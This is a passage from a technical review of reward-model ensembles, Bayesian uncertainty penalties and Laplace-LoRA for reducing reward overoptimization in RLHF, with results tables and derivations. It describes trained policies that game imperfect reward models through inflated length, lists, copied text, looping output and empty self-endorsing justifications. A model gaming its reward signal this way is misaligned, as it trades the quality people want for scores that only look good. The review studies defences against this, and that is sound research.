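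They also measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on unsupported responses, meaning those with a token (a word or part of a word) that was impossible at that point according to a model of the reward model's training data. The two agreed on 58.1% of comparisons between unsupported responses, compared with 75.9% between supported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues suggest that all the members overestimate such responses together, as with response C in the example.

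A variance penalty did worse than no ensemble on one task and better on another in experiments by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used Pythia models and Qwen2.5, a newer family from Alibaba. The judge for the smaller policies was a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and for the larger ones it was GPT-4.1 Nano. These are the rates at which the judge preferred a policy's response to a human-written one:

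| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

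On AlpacaFarm, the task most like Coste and colleagues', training against a single reward model made the policy worse. The ensemble prevented this but left the policy about as good as it was before training. On summaries, where a single model brought large gains, the ensemble lost part of those gains or did harm.

Ono and colleagues put the ensemble at a disadvantage by using only three members and making each one smaller to keep the total number of parameters equal. However, larger members did not help in the Pythia 1B runs on summaries. Several of the ensemble results also come from a single run. Both this study and that of Dai and colleagues propose a rival method and treat ensembles as a baseline, although Ono and colleagues tuned every method on the judge's win rate.

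Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would also help when developers keep collecting new comparisons during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) took up this question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, training a new proxy in each round on responses from the latest policy. Their ensembles combined the proxies from successive rounds, so the members were trained on different data.

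With proxies of 70 million parameters, the mean of these models was not significantly better than the newest one alone, and training one model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. At 160 million parameters, the mean and worst-case rules improved the most and came close to the model trained on all the comparisons by the fourth round. Both sizes are small, and the improvement does not fit a simple pattern in which ensembles matter less as proxies grow.

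*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses school mathematics problems with known answers instead of a gold reward model. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to the answer "Yes" when judging a solution. One was the policy, and the other three were fixed models from different developers. The reward curve was smoother than with a single judge. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

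## Ensembles that share a pretrained model and ensembles that do not

Gleave and Irving suspected that fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are too similar for their disagreement to be very informative, and Coste and colleagues built all their ensembles from such copies. In December 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested this with reward models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. These models disagreed more on unfamiliar responses than fine-tuned copies of one model did, and averaging their scores gave a better reward to optimize. But they all overrated some of the same things, such as extra length in summaries, and reinforcement learning still exploited these shared errors.

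### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained models from T5, a family of Google language models, from scratch, five at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The models learned to restore missing pieces of web text. Each run's seed determined its starting weights and its sample of text. No run got through the whole collection even once, so the five models at each size saw different text from the same source.

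They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tuned ensemble consists of five models from the same pretraining run, while a pretrain ensemble takes each of its five from a different run. Both use the same architecture, preference data and number of members.

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks and from labels on single examples for the third.

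Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model, T5-XXL, as the judge and fine-tuned it on the same preference data. Because T5-XXL might make the same errors as the smaller models, they also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, to choose between responses. They ran it eight times on each pair in each order and took the majority choice.

### Equal accuracy, different favourites

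On held-out Reddit comparisons, the 25 reward models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. On the dialogue task, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points. The smaller models were less accurate, but their accuracy varied just as little, so held-out accuracy gave no reason to choose one model over another of the same size.

The models differed much more in which responses they scored highest. For each Reddit post, Eisenstein and colleagues drew up to 64 summaries, let one reward model choose its favourite, and had the other models score that choice. These are the average rewards at 3 billion parameters:

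| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Choosing from 64 summaries instead of taking just one raised the reward by 2.21 points, as scored by the model used to choose. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining. If 76% is closer to the truth, scoring with the models that shared pretraining revealed less than half of the exaggeration. The true gain could be even smaller, because separately pretrained models also share some errors.

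The 76% is almost the same for 4, 16 and 64 summaries, so drawing more samples from the same policy did not make the models disagree more in relative terms. Larger models did not close the gap either, as the confirmed share was 80% at 220 million parameters and 74% at 770 million.

Two reward models often preferred different summaries. When choosing from 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models with the same pretraining picked the same one 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two with different pretraining. With 64 summaries, the rates fell to 43% and 26%.

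Agreement between the reward models fell further during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining. A useful uncertainty estimate should grow like this as the policy moves away from the training data, but these correlations don't measure whether the models disagreed most about the responses they had scored wrongly.

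### What separate pretraining gained

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the benefit in best-of-n sampling by how often T5-XXL scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy. The ensembles below used the mean of their members' scores.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuned ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
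| Reddit summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble did best in every row. The fine-tuned ensemble achieved about 40% of the pretrain ensemble's improvement over a single model on summaries and 50–70% on dialogue. The gains are a few percentage points, about what a developer might get from a moderately larger reward model.

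In reinforcement learning, overoptimization shows up when a weaker KL penalty lowers the judge's score. On Reddit summaries, T5-XXL's average reward changed as follows when the KL coefficient went from 0.03 to 0.01:

| Reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuned ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
| 770M | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
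| 3B | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

At 770 million parameters, only the pretrain ensemble kept improving. At 220 million, every reward overoptimized. At 3 billion none did, and the two kinds of ensemble ended up level. Their medians differed more, at 2.21 for the fine-tuned ensemble and 2.43 for the pretrain ensemble. (Policies trained with the same KL coefficient can still end up at different distances from the starting policy, so comparisons across a row are only rough.)

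PaLM-2-Large judged only the 3-billion-parameter models. In best-of-n sampling, it also favoured ensembles over single models. It favoured pretrain over fine-tuned ensembles on Reddit summaries, but the difference on dialogue was not significant. In reinforcement learning, it detected more overoptimization than T5-XXL did, and win rates fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. A judge fine-tuned on the same preference data as the proxy reward models can therefore miss errors that an outside judge catches.

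These gains came mostly from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the members' standard deviation from the mean. Across two tasks, three model sizes and both kinds of ensemble, this beat the plain mean in only three of 12 best-of-n comparisons, all on Reddit summaries with the smaller models. For the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble, it lowered the win rate on summaries from 90.0% to 89.5%, and using the lowest member's score lowered it to 88.3%. Coste and colleagues got better results from a variance penalty, but they tuned its coefficient, while Eisenstein and colleagues fixed theirs at 1.

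This experiment supports Gleave and Irving's conjecture about uncertainty only indirectly. Separately pretrained ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar responses and gave a better average, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not report how well the disagreement predicted the error of each response.

### Why a shared error leaves no trace

Let each of K members have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of the mean's error comes from adding up K variances and K(K−1) covariances and dividing by K²:

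$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

The spread of the scores behaves differently. All members score the same response, so subtracting its true reward from every score leaves the spread unchanged, and the spread of the scores equals the spread of the errors. Any error that all members share cancels as well. The expected sample variance is

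$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive both results. They divide by K instead of K − 1 when computing the spread, which makes it slightly smaller. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the formulas give

| Members | Variance of the mean's error | Expected spread (variance) | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
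| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 1.19 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

The spread among five members understates the variance of their mean's error by a factor of 4.2. Adding members barely changes this, because a larger ensemble estimates the spread more precisely but the expected spread stays at 0.2. Lowering the correlation between members makes their mean more accurate and brings the spread closer to the variance of the mean's error. At ρ = 0.5, five members have an expected spread of 0.5, and the variance of their mean's error is 0.6.

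A developer could correct for a constant factor of 4.2 by tuning the penalty coefficient, but ρ varies from response to response. Suppose that the members make almost the same errors on one kind of overrated answer, with ρ = 0.98. The mean's error then has a variance of 0.98 but the expected spread is only 0.02, a factor of 49. A coefficient that suits ordinary responses would be about 12 times too small for these answers, where optimization can raise the reward most.

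The understatement matters when the ensemble is used to select responses. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the ensemble mean's error has Gaussian-like tails and variance v, the expected error of the response selected by best-of-n sampling is at most √(2v log n). For n = 64, this limit is 2.6 with the true variance of 0.84 and 1.3 with the spread of 0.2, so a developer who relied on the spread would calculate a limit on overrating about half as large as the correct one.

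Afrin and Shihab prove that no formula can extract the shared error from the scores without further assumptions. Suppose all five members score an answer with bullet points one point above the same answer in plain prose. Either people value the bullet points at one point, or all five members are wrong by one point. The scores are identical either way, so only outside information, such as human labels or answers that a program can check, can tell the two cases apart.

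The same issue limits the proof in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging reduces reward hacking. The theorem assumes that ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution of approximations to the gold reward, such as separate training runs. Runs that start from one pretrained model are independent only conditional on that model, so their average converges to the reward that the model tends to produce after fine-tuning, including its errors.

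### Features that every member overrated

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the policies' outputs had drifted far from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five, using reward models with 770 million parameters:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries copied more from the post, and the longest stretch of matching characters also doubled.
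- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries lost most of their specific detail, which the researchers measured by how many contained numbers.

The pretrain ensemble prevented none of these changes. The policies trained against its individual members drifted in the same way, although only three of the five reached about 50% for lists. Because the ensemble's reward here was the plain mean of its members' rewards, the experiment shows that averaging does not prevent these changes, but it does not directly show that a penalty on the spread would also fail.

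The preference data explains some of these habits better than others. Raters' preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, and optimization greatly amplified both tendencies. Lists are harder to explain because they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The reward models may have learned to reward something that often accompanies lists, or the preference may have another cause.

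Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to extrapolation. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the model scores two answers about equally, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy's responses into regions where all ensemble members make the same extrapolation errors.

Here is a made-up example. Every member has learned that longer summaries are better, and its reward rises by w for each unit of extra length z. Across members, w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a variance penalty whose coefficient is 0.5, the value that Coste and colleagues used, the penalized reward is

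$$0.5\,z - 0.5\,(0.05\,z)^2$$

This peaks at z = 200. If people stop wanting more length at z = 2, the peak is at a value of z 100 times too large. The spread does grow as length moves away from the data, but the members agree so closely on the slope that the reward grows much faster than the spread. If w had a standard deviation of 0.5, so that some members penalized length, the peak would be at z = 2.

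They suggest, without testing either, that MC dropout and epistemic neural networks (the approach behind the epinet) may have the same fault, since neither is designed to become more uncertain with distance from the training data. The three-weight example is consistent with this suspicion about dropout, which assigned no uncertainty there to a feature absent from the data. They recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift from the preference data.

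### Is shared pretraining the cause?

The two kinds of ensemble have the same architecture, preference data and number of members, and the pretrain ensemble does better in best-of-n sampling at all three sizes on both comparison tasks. This is good evidence that sharing a pretrained model makes reward models err together. But the pretraining seed changes both the starting weights and the sample of web text, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

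The evidence is limited because the largest members had only 3 billion parameters and T5-XXL, rather than people, judged the results. T5-XXL was pretrained separately from the members, so it can catch errors peculiar to one pretraining run, but it learned from the same preference data and would tend to repeat errors that come from that data. It is therefore better suited to showing the benefit of separate pretraining than the limits of that benefit. On dialogue, its accuracy was 71.5%, only slightly better than the 69.2% of the models it judged.

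Shared pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, since the pretrain ensembles failed too. Their members still shared an architecture, a source of web text and preference data. On news summaries, both kinds of ensemble helped little and hardly differed. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that writing very little is an easy way to score well on factual consistency, and that every ensemble member rewards it.

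*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect. The study had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than did those built on Google's Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

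To rule out differences in preference data, they trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. The dialogue reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues were trained on about 22,000 comparisons, so pretraining probably still strongly influenced their scores.

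This is stronger evidence that the models differ than that either is wrong, because nobody can say whether "freedom" or "love" is the correct answer, and the test used mostly one-word responses. Llama and Gemma also differ in many ways besides the seed. Still, two reward models that inherit opposite leanings would disagree about such answers, whereas five copies of one of them would not.

### Forcing LoRA members apart

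Pretraining a large model several times to build an ensemble is very expensive. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead kept one pretrained model and trained its LoRA adapters to differ from one another. They found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates and suspected that the members were too similar. LoRA's up-projection matrix B starts at zero, so all members begin with identical outputs.

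Their training objective, which they maximize, adds a reward for diversity:

$$\sum \log \sigma\big(\bar r(x,y^+) - \bar r(x,y^-)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert A \rVert_*}{\lVert A \rVert_F}$$

Here r̄ is the mean reward of the five members, and λ is the weight of the diversity term, which the method averages over layers. A is the members' down-projection matrices for one layer, stacked vertically. The numerator is the nuclear norm of A, which is the sum of its singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If each member's matrix had a single row and all five rows had the same norm, the ratio would be 1 when the rows were identical and √5, or about 2.24, when they were all perpendicular.

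Ensemble members whose trained weights differ may still make similar errors, because they share frozen pretrained weights and the objective includes no term for responses outside the training data. The data term also constrains only the mean of the members' reward differences. Two members that give differences of +3 and −1 fit a comparison exactly as well as two that both give +1, so some of the spread between members may reflect the training objective rather than a lack of data.

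The measured effects on the reward models were small. All ensembles had five members:

| Pretrained model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350M | one model, all weights | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT, 350M | LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT, 350M | diverse LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, 7B | one model, all weights | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama 2, 7B | LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
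| Llama 2, 7B | diverse LoRA ensemble | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term helped the Llama models slightly and did not help the OPT models. The calibration errors are hard to interpret because they are so large. A reward model that is right 70% of the time would have an error of 0.20 if its confidence were always 50% and 0.30 if it were always 100%. Zhai and colleagues sort pairs by the reward difference between the preferred and the rejected response and count a pair as correct if that difference is positive. As described, this method makes the accuracy in nearly every bin 0% or 100%, so the calibration error mainly measures how far the predictions are from certainty. The paper also rescales the rewards so that the largest difference in the test set corresponds to 99% confidence. This means one extreme pair sets the scale for all the others.

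How the uncertainty grew during optimization is more informative. The ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50 from its starting point, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of over-optimized policies at 50 to 100. With the diversity term, the uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range and so tracked distance from the starting policy better, though Zhai and colleagues did not compare it with the error of individual responses.

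They also ran reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, using four seeds, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and the 6-billion-parameter gold model that had labelled the comparisons. Optimizing the mean of the diverse ensemble led to clear overoptimization. Subtracting the uncertainty eliminated the overoptimization and raised the gold reward, while the proxy reward ended up lower. The full method reached a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF at a smaller KL divergence, which is stronger evidence than a delay in the decline would be.

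The result supports the uncertainty penalty more than the diversity term, because the RLHF baseline used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model and Zhai and colleagues did not report gold rewards for a penalty based on an ordinary LoRA ensemble. The full method also beat RLHF on dialogue, but the gold model there had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward models' 7 billion. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may be too cautious about good responses close to the training data.

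### Members from different data or model families

Varying the preference data takes less compute than varying the pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because both models shared the same pretraining data, the gap may understate the real error. Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from successive rounds of data, so the members had quite different training sets, but these ensembles still did no better than one model trained on all the data.

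A developer can also combine reward models from different companies, which differ in far more than their random seed. Afrin and Shihab tested this with three reward models built on Microsoft's DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, using a Llama-based reward model as a stand-in for the truth. A panel of two DeBERTa models, Gemma and Mistral was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. This implies an average error correlation of a little over 0.5, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for the pairs of DeBERTa models they tested.

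The direction is what one would expect if mixing families helps, but Afrin and Shihab draw no conclusion from it because they ran only a few panels. They prove that noise in the stand-in is indistinguishable from an error shared by all members, so the panel may be worth more than 1.5. The choice of stand-in matters a great deal, since two candidates from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

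A second test used mathematics problems with known answers and every subset of the five models. Selecting answers by the mean score of all five gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). With 32 candidates per problem, selecting by the mean gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems and selecting by an uncertainty-penalized score for 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. The policy was a small model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish the two scores.

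Language models used as judges show the same limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from several model families was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items (about 50), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors coincide more often when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when both are accurate. Mixing families should therefore help, but perhaps less as the models improve.

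Style bias is another reason to choose a reward model from a different family than the policy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that biases persist even in the best reward models and that some of these models favour the style of their own base model, which would inflate the reward of any policy built on it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained T5 policies against T5 reward models in their summarization tasks, so every ensemble member could have had this bias.

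*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* put the most optimization pressure on a mixed panel. Accuracy on mathematics problems collapsed even though the reward averaged the verdicts of models from four developers, because the policy had learned formulaic reasoning that most of the judges endorsed. When the policy acted as its own judge, it produced empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and kept repeating its final answer. Giving the judge some true answers worked better than adding judges. In that setting, including the true answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and doing so for 1% caused only a slight decline.

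## Laplace-LoRA against ensembles in best-of-n sampling

A Laplace approximation needs only one reward model, while an ensemble needs several, which can all be wrong in the same way. Laplace-LoRA puts a Gaussian posterior on the small matrices added in fine-tuning. In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied it to a reward model and subtracted the resulting uncertainty from its scores during best-of-n sampling. The penalty reduced overoptimization and also improved an ensemble when added to it. But their ensemble baseline used only the mean of its members' scores, so the experiment does not show whether Laplace-LoRA or an ensemble gives the better uncertainty estimate.

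### One small proxy and 12.5 million responses

The setup closely follows that of Coste and colleagues, and Thomas Coste worked on both papers. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with responses. It wrote two responses to each training prompt, and AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better one. Yang and colleagues then trained a proxy reward model on these choices, starting from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. (This is the network that Coste and colleagues counted as 44 million parameters, since they left out the layer that predicts the next word.)

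Coste and colleagues trained all the weights, whereas Yang and colleagues trained only rank-8 LoRA adapters. If the adapters covered just the attention layers, a common choice, they had about 98,000 weights, or 0.2% of the network. The Laplace posterior covers only the adapter weights.

The Laplace approximation gives each response a variance Λ. The penalty subtracted from the proxy reward model's score was either k√Λ or kΛ, with k between 1 and 30. The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and the gold model scored the responses each method selected.

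Comparing methods at the same n is fair because the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling depends only on n, not on the score used to rank the samples. A better gold reward at the same n therefore can't come from staying closer to the starting policy, as it can in reinforcement learning.

Each variance takes a backward pass through the reward model, for a total of 12.5 million passes. In ordinary use a developer could skip most of them by working down from the highest unpenalized score and stopping when the next one is below the best penalized score so far. The penalty never raises a score, so none of the remaining responses could win.

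### Four methods and a missing comparison

Yang and colleagues plot normalized rewards and describe the results in words, without giving sizes:

| Method | Score used for ranking | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | the proxy's score | rises, then falls at large n |
| Single model with Laplace | the proxy's score minus k√Λ or kΛ | considerably better than the single model |
| Ensemble | mean of the members' scores | significantly better than the single model |
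| Ensemble with Laplace | mean score minus a Laplace penalty | better than the ensemble |

The single model's gold reward fell only at a large KL divergence, which fits Coste and colleagues' finding that overoptimization is hard to observe in best-of-n sampling without label noise. Coste and colleagues' results also varied a lot with the random seed, and Yang and colleagues don't say how many seeds their single-model curve represents.

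One figure compares the single model with and without the Laplace penalty, and another compares the single model, the ensemble and the ensemble with Laplace. Neither compares a single Laplace model with the ensemble, so the figures don't directly show whether it could replace one. The claimed gains over ensembles come from combining the two methods, which takes several models as well as the Laplace computation.

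The two kinds of penalty performed similarly at moderate k. At larger k, the standard-deviation penalty did much more damage than the variance penalty. A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose that the standard deviation is always a fifth of the size of the score s. For positive scores, the penalized scores are then

$$s - 0.2\,k\,s \qquad \text{and} \qquad s - 0.04\,k\,s^2$$

The standard-deviation penalty leaves the ranking of positive scores unchanged when k is below 5. Above 5 it reverses the ranking, so the winner is a response with a score near zero. With the variance penalty, the preferred score is near 12.5/k, so it falls gradually as k grows, from 2.5 at k = 5 to about 0.4 at k = 30.

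### An ensemble without its disagreement

The ensemble's members were LoRA reward models built on the same pretrained network, and they differed only in the adapters' starting values and the order of the data. Yang and colleagues mention that Zhai and colleagues had criticized this kind of ensemble for having members that are too similar.

Averaging can still help when ensemble members are similar. Subtracting their disagreement might also have helped, as it did for Coste and colleagues with a proxy reward model of the same size. Yang and colleagues did not include that rule. They found that averaging helps and that a Laplace penalty helps with or without it, but they did not compare the Laplace variance with the ensemble's variance.

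The combination does not use the members' disagreement either. With K members, where member i gives the score rᵢ and the Laplace variance Λᵢ, the version with the variance penalty is

$$\tilde r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i \;-\; \frac{k}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Lambda_i$$

The second sum, divided by K², is the variance of an average of K independent Gaussians. But the members share data and pretraining, so their errors are correlated and the formula understates the variance of the mean's error. A larger k can partly offset this understatement.

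The formula leaves out the spread of the scores rᵢ, and no value of k can make up for that. In the earlier example of combining scores, every member scores response A at about 2, while four members score the worse response B at 1 and the fifth scores it at 7. If every Laplace variance is 0.09, the formula gives both responses a variance of 0.018, so B wins with a mean of 2.2 against 2.0, however large k is.

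A more natural combination treats each member as one possible version of the truth. The variance then has a term for the spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Lambda_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

This gives about 0.09 for A and 5.85 for B, so A ranks first even when k is small. Yang and colleagues did not test this version.

### What a growing penalty shows

In the proxy-reward curves, the effect of the Laplace penalty grew with KL divergence. Yang and colleagues call this a promising sign that the method detects overconfident scores on OOD responses. According to Yu and colleagues, a penalty of this kind requires uncertainty that is small on typical responses and large on atypical ones, so that the penalized score does not exceed the true reward and stays close to it for good responses. Such uncertainty should make the penalty grow with KL divergence, but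 other things can too.

Even a random penalty can produce a gap that grows with n. Suppose the penalty is unrelated to a response's quality and varies as much as the scores do. If both are Gaussian, ranking by the penalized score lowers the selected response's unpenalized score by about 0.5 standard deviations at n = 16 and about 1.1 at n = 12,500. If the curves show unpenalized scores, a widening gap is therefore weak evidence about the uncertainty estimates.

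If they show penalized scores, the growth is more informative, because a random penalty would shrink that gap. The growth would mean that high-scoring responses tend to have a larger Λ, but this can happen for a reason unrelated to errors. In a linear head, doubling all the features doubles the reward and quadruples the Laplace variance, whether or not the reward is correct.

Such a variance could even improve the gold reward. In the example above with k = 5, the variance penalty favours scores near 2.5, which would prevent a decline caused by extreme scores. But it would penalize an overrated response and an excellent one equally if they had the same score. A useful control would be to penalize the squared score directly and check whether Λ gives better results.

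The curves are also a weak test of whether Λ has the right scale, because trying many values of k hides any uniform error in scale. The prior precision λ sets the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar features, which changing k cannot alter. Yang and colleagues trained the adapters with no weight decay, so training did not fix λ, and they do not report its value. Without weight decay, the three-weight example gives feature 1 a variance of 1/(9 + λ) and the unseen feature 3 a variance of 1/λ. The second is 10 times the first when λ = 1, 91 times when λ = 0.1 and only 1.9 times when λ = 10.

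The experiment produced the data for a more direct test, because at small n the method for estimating the curves uses the gold score of nearly every response. But the researchers did not report the correlation between error and variance, either overall or among the responses with the highest proxy scores.

Best-of-n sampling is also a fairly mild test of OOD behaviour. The same policy generated the candidates and the proxy's training pairs, so a selected response is a rare sample from a familiar source. The looping text that the proxy scored at 7.1 came from reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues use this kind of failure to motivate their method but do not report the text's Laplace variance, which would have shown whether the method can flag such failures.

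### The claim about reinforcement learning

They conclude that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, where Laplace-LoRA "achieves the highest gold reward without the application of KL penalty". But their results section covers only best-of-n sampling, and the appendix they cite for details of the reinforcement learning describes only supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training. Their one reinforcement-learning result shows a single proxy reward model being overoptimized without an uncertainty penalty.

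The February 2024 version of Yang and colleagues' paper compares a single model with and without the Laplace penalty, and concludes only that the penalty reduces overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. The July version adds the ensemble and the sentence about reinforcement learning, but its abstract still mentions only best-of-n sampling. The reinforcement learning experiments may exist, but neither version includes evidence to judge them by.

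The comparison between versions does give some support to the best-of-n result. In February the proxy had a dropout rate of 0.1 and a maximum length of 300 tokens, and in July it had no dropout and a maximum of 500. The Laplace penalty helped in both. (The February version also gives the KL formula with a plus sign where there should be a minus, which would overstate the distance by about 2 nats at large n.)

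The missing reinforcement-learning results matter because that is where uncertainty penalties helped Coste and colleagues most.

### One fine-tuned model at the centre

The penalty can correct an overrated response only if the variance of that response is large.

The variance depends on how the reward would change with each adapter weight. In one layer with input a, the pretrained matrix W₀ and the adapter matrices A and B, the output is W₀a + BAa. Let δ be the vector of derivatives of the reward with respect to that output. The derivatives with respect to the adapter matrices are then

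$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial B} = \delta\,(Aa)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial A} = B^{\top}\delta\,a^{\top}$$

Everything in these formulas except A and B comes from running the network, and nearly all its weights come from pretraining. If the pretrained network processes a looping text almost exactly as it processes a good answer, a and δ will be almost the same for both in every layer, so the looping text will get nearly the same reward and variance. The posterior doesn't include other pretrained networks that might process the text differently.

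Eisenstein and colleagues found that comparing separately pretrained reward models revealed more overestimated rewards than comparing models with the same pretraining. This matters for Laplace-LoRA because its posterior covers only models with the same pretraining, and only those near one trained solution.

### Later Bayesian reward models

Yang and colleagues' paper is still the usual example of a Bayesian reward model, as in the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026). Later work has mostly used other posteriors. *RewardUQ* mentions Laplace-LoRA as related work, but the LoRA method in its comparison is an ensemble. Cercola and colleagues used a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose which comparisons to send to raters.

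Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained the language model's adapters in the ordinary way and put probability distributions on the two non-negative vectors that come after them. The reward is the product of these vectors. One describes the response, and the other holds weights shared by all responses and acts as the final layer. The priors push most entries towards zero, and training learns an approximate posterior for both vectors.

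They compared this model with a standard Bradley–Terry reward model and an ensemble. These are the accuracies for models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and trained on 40,000 comparisons from a dataset called Unified-Feedback:

| Test set | Single model | Ensemble | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, held out | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
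| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

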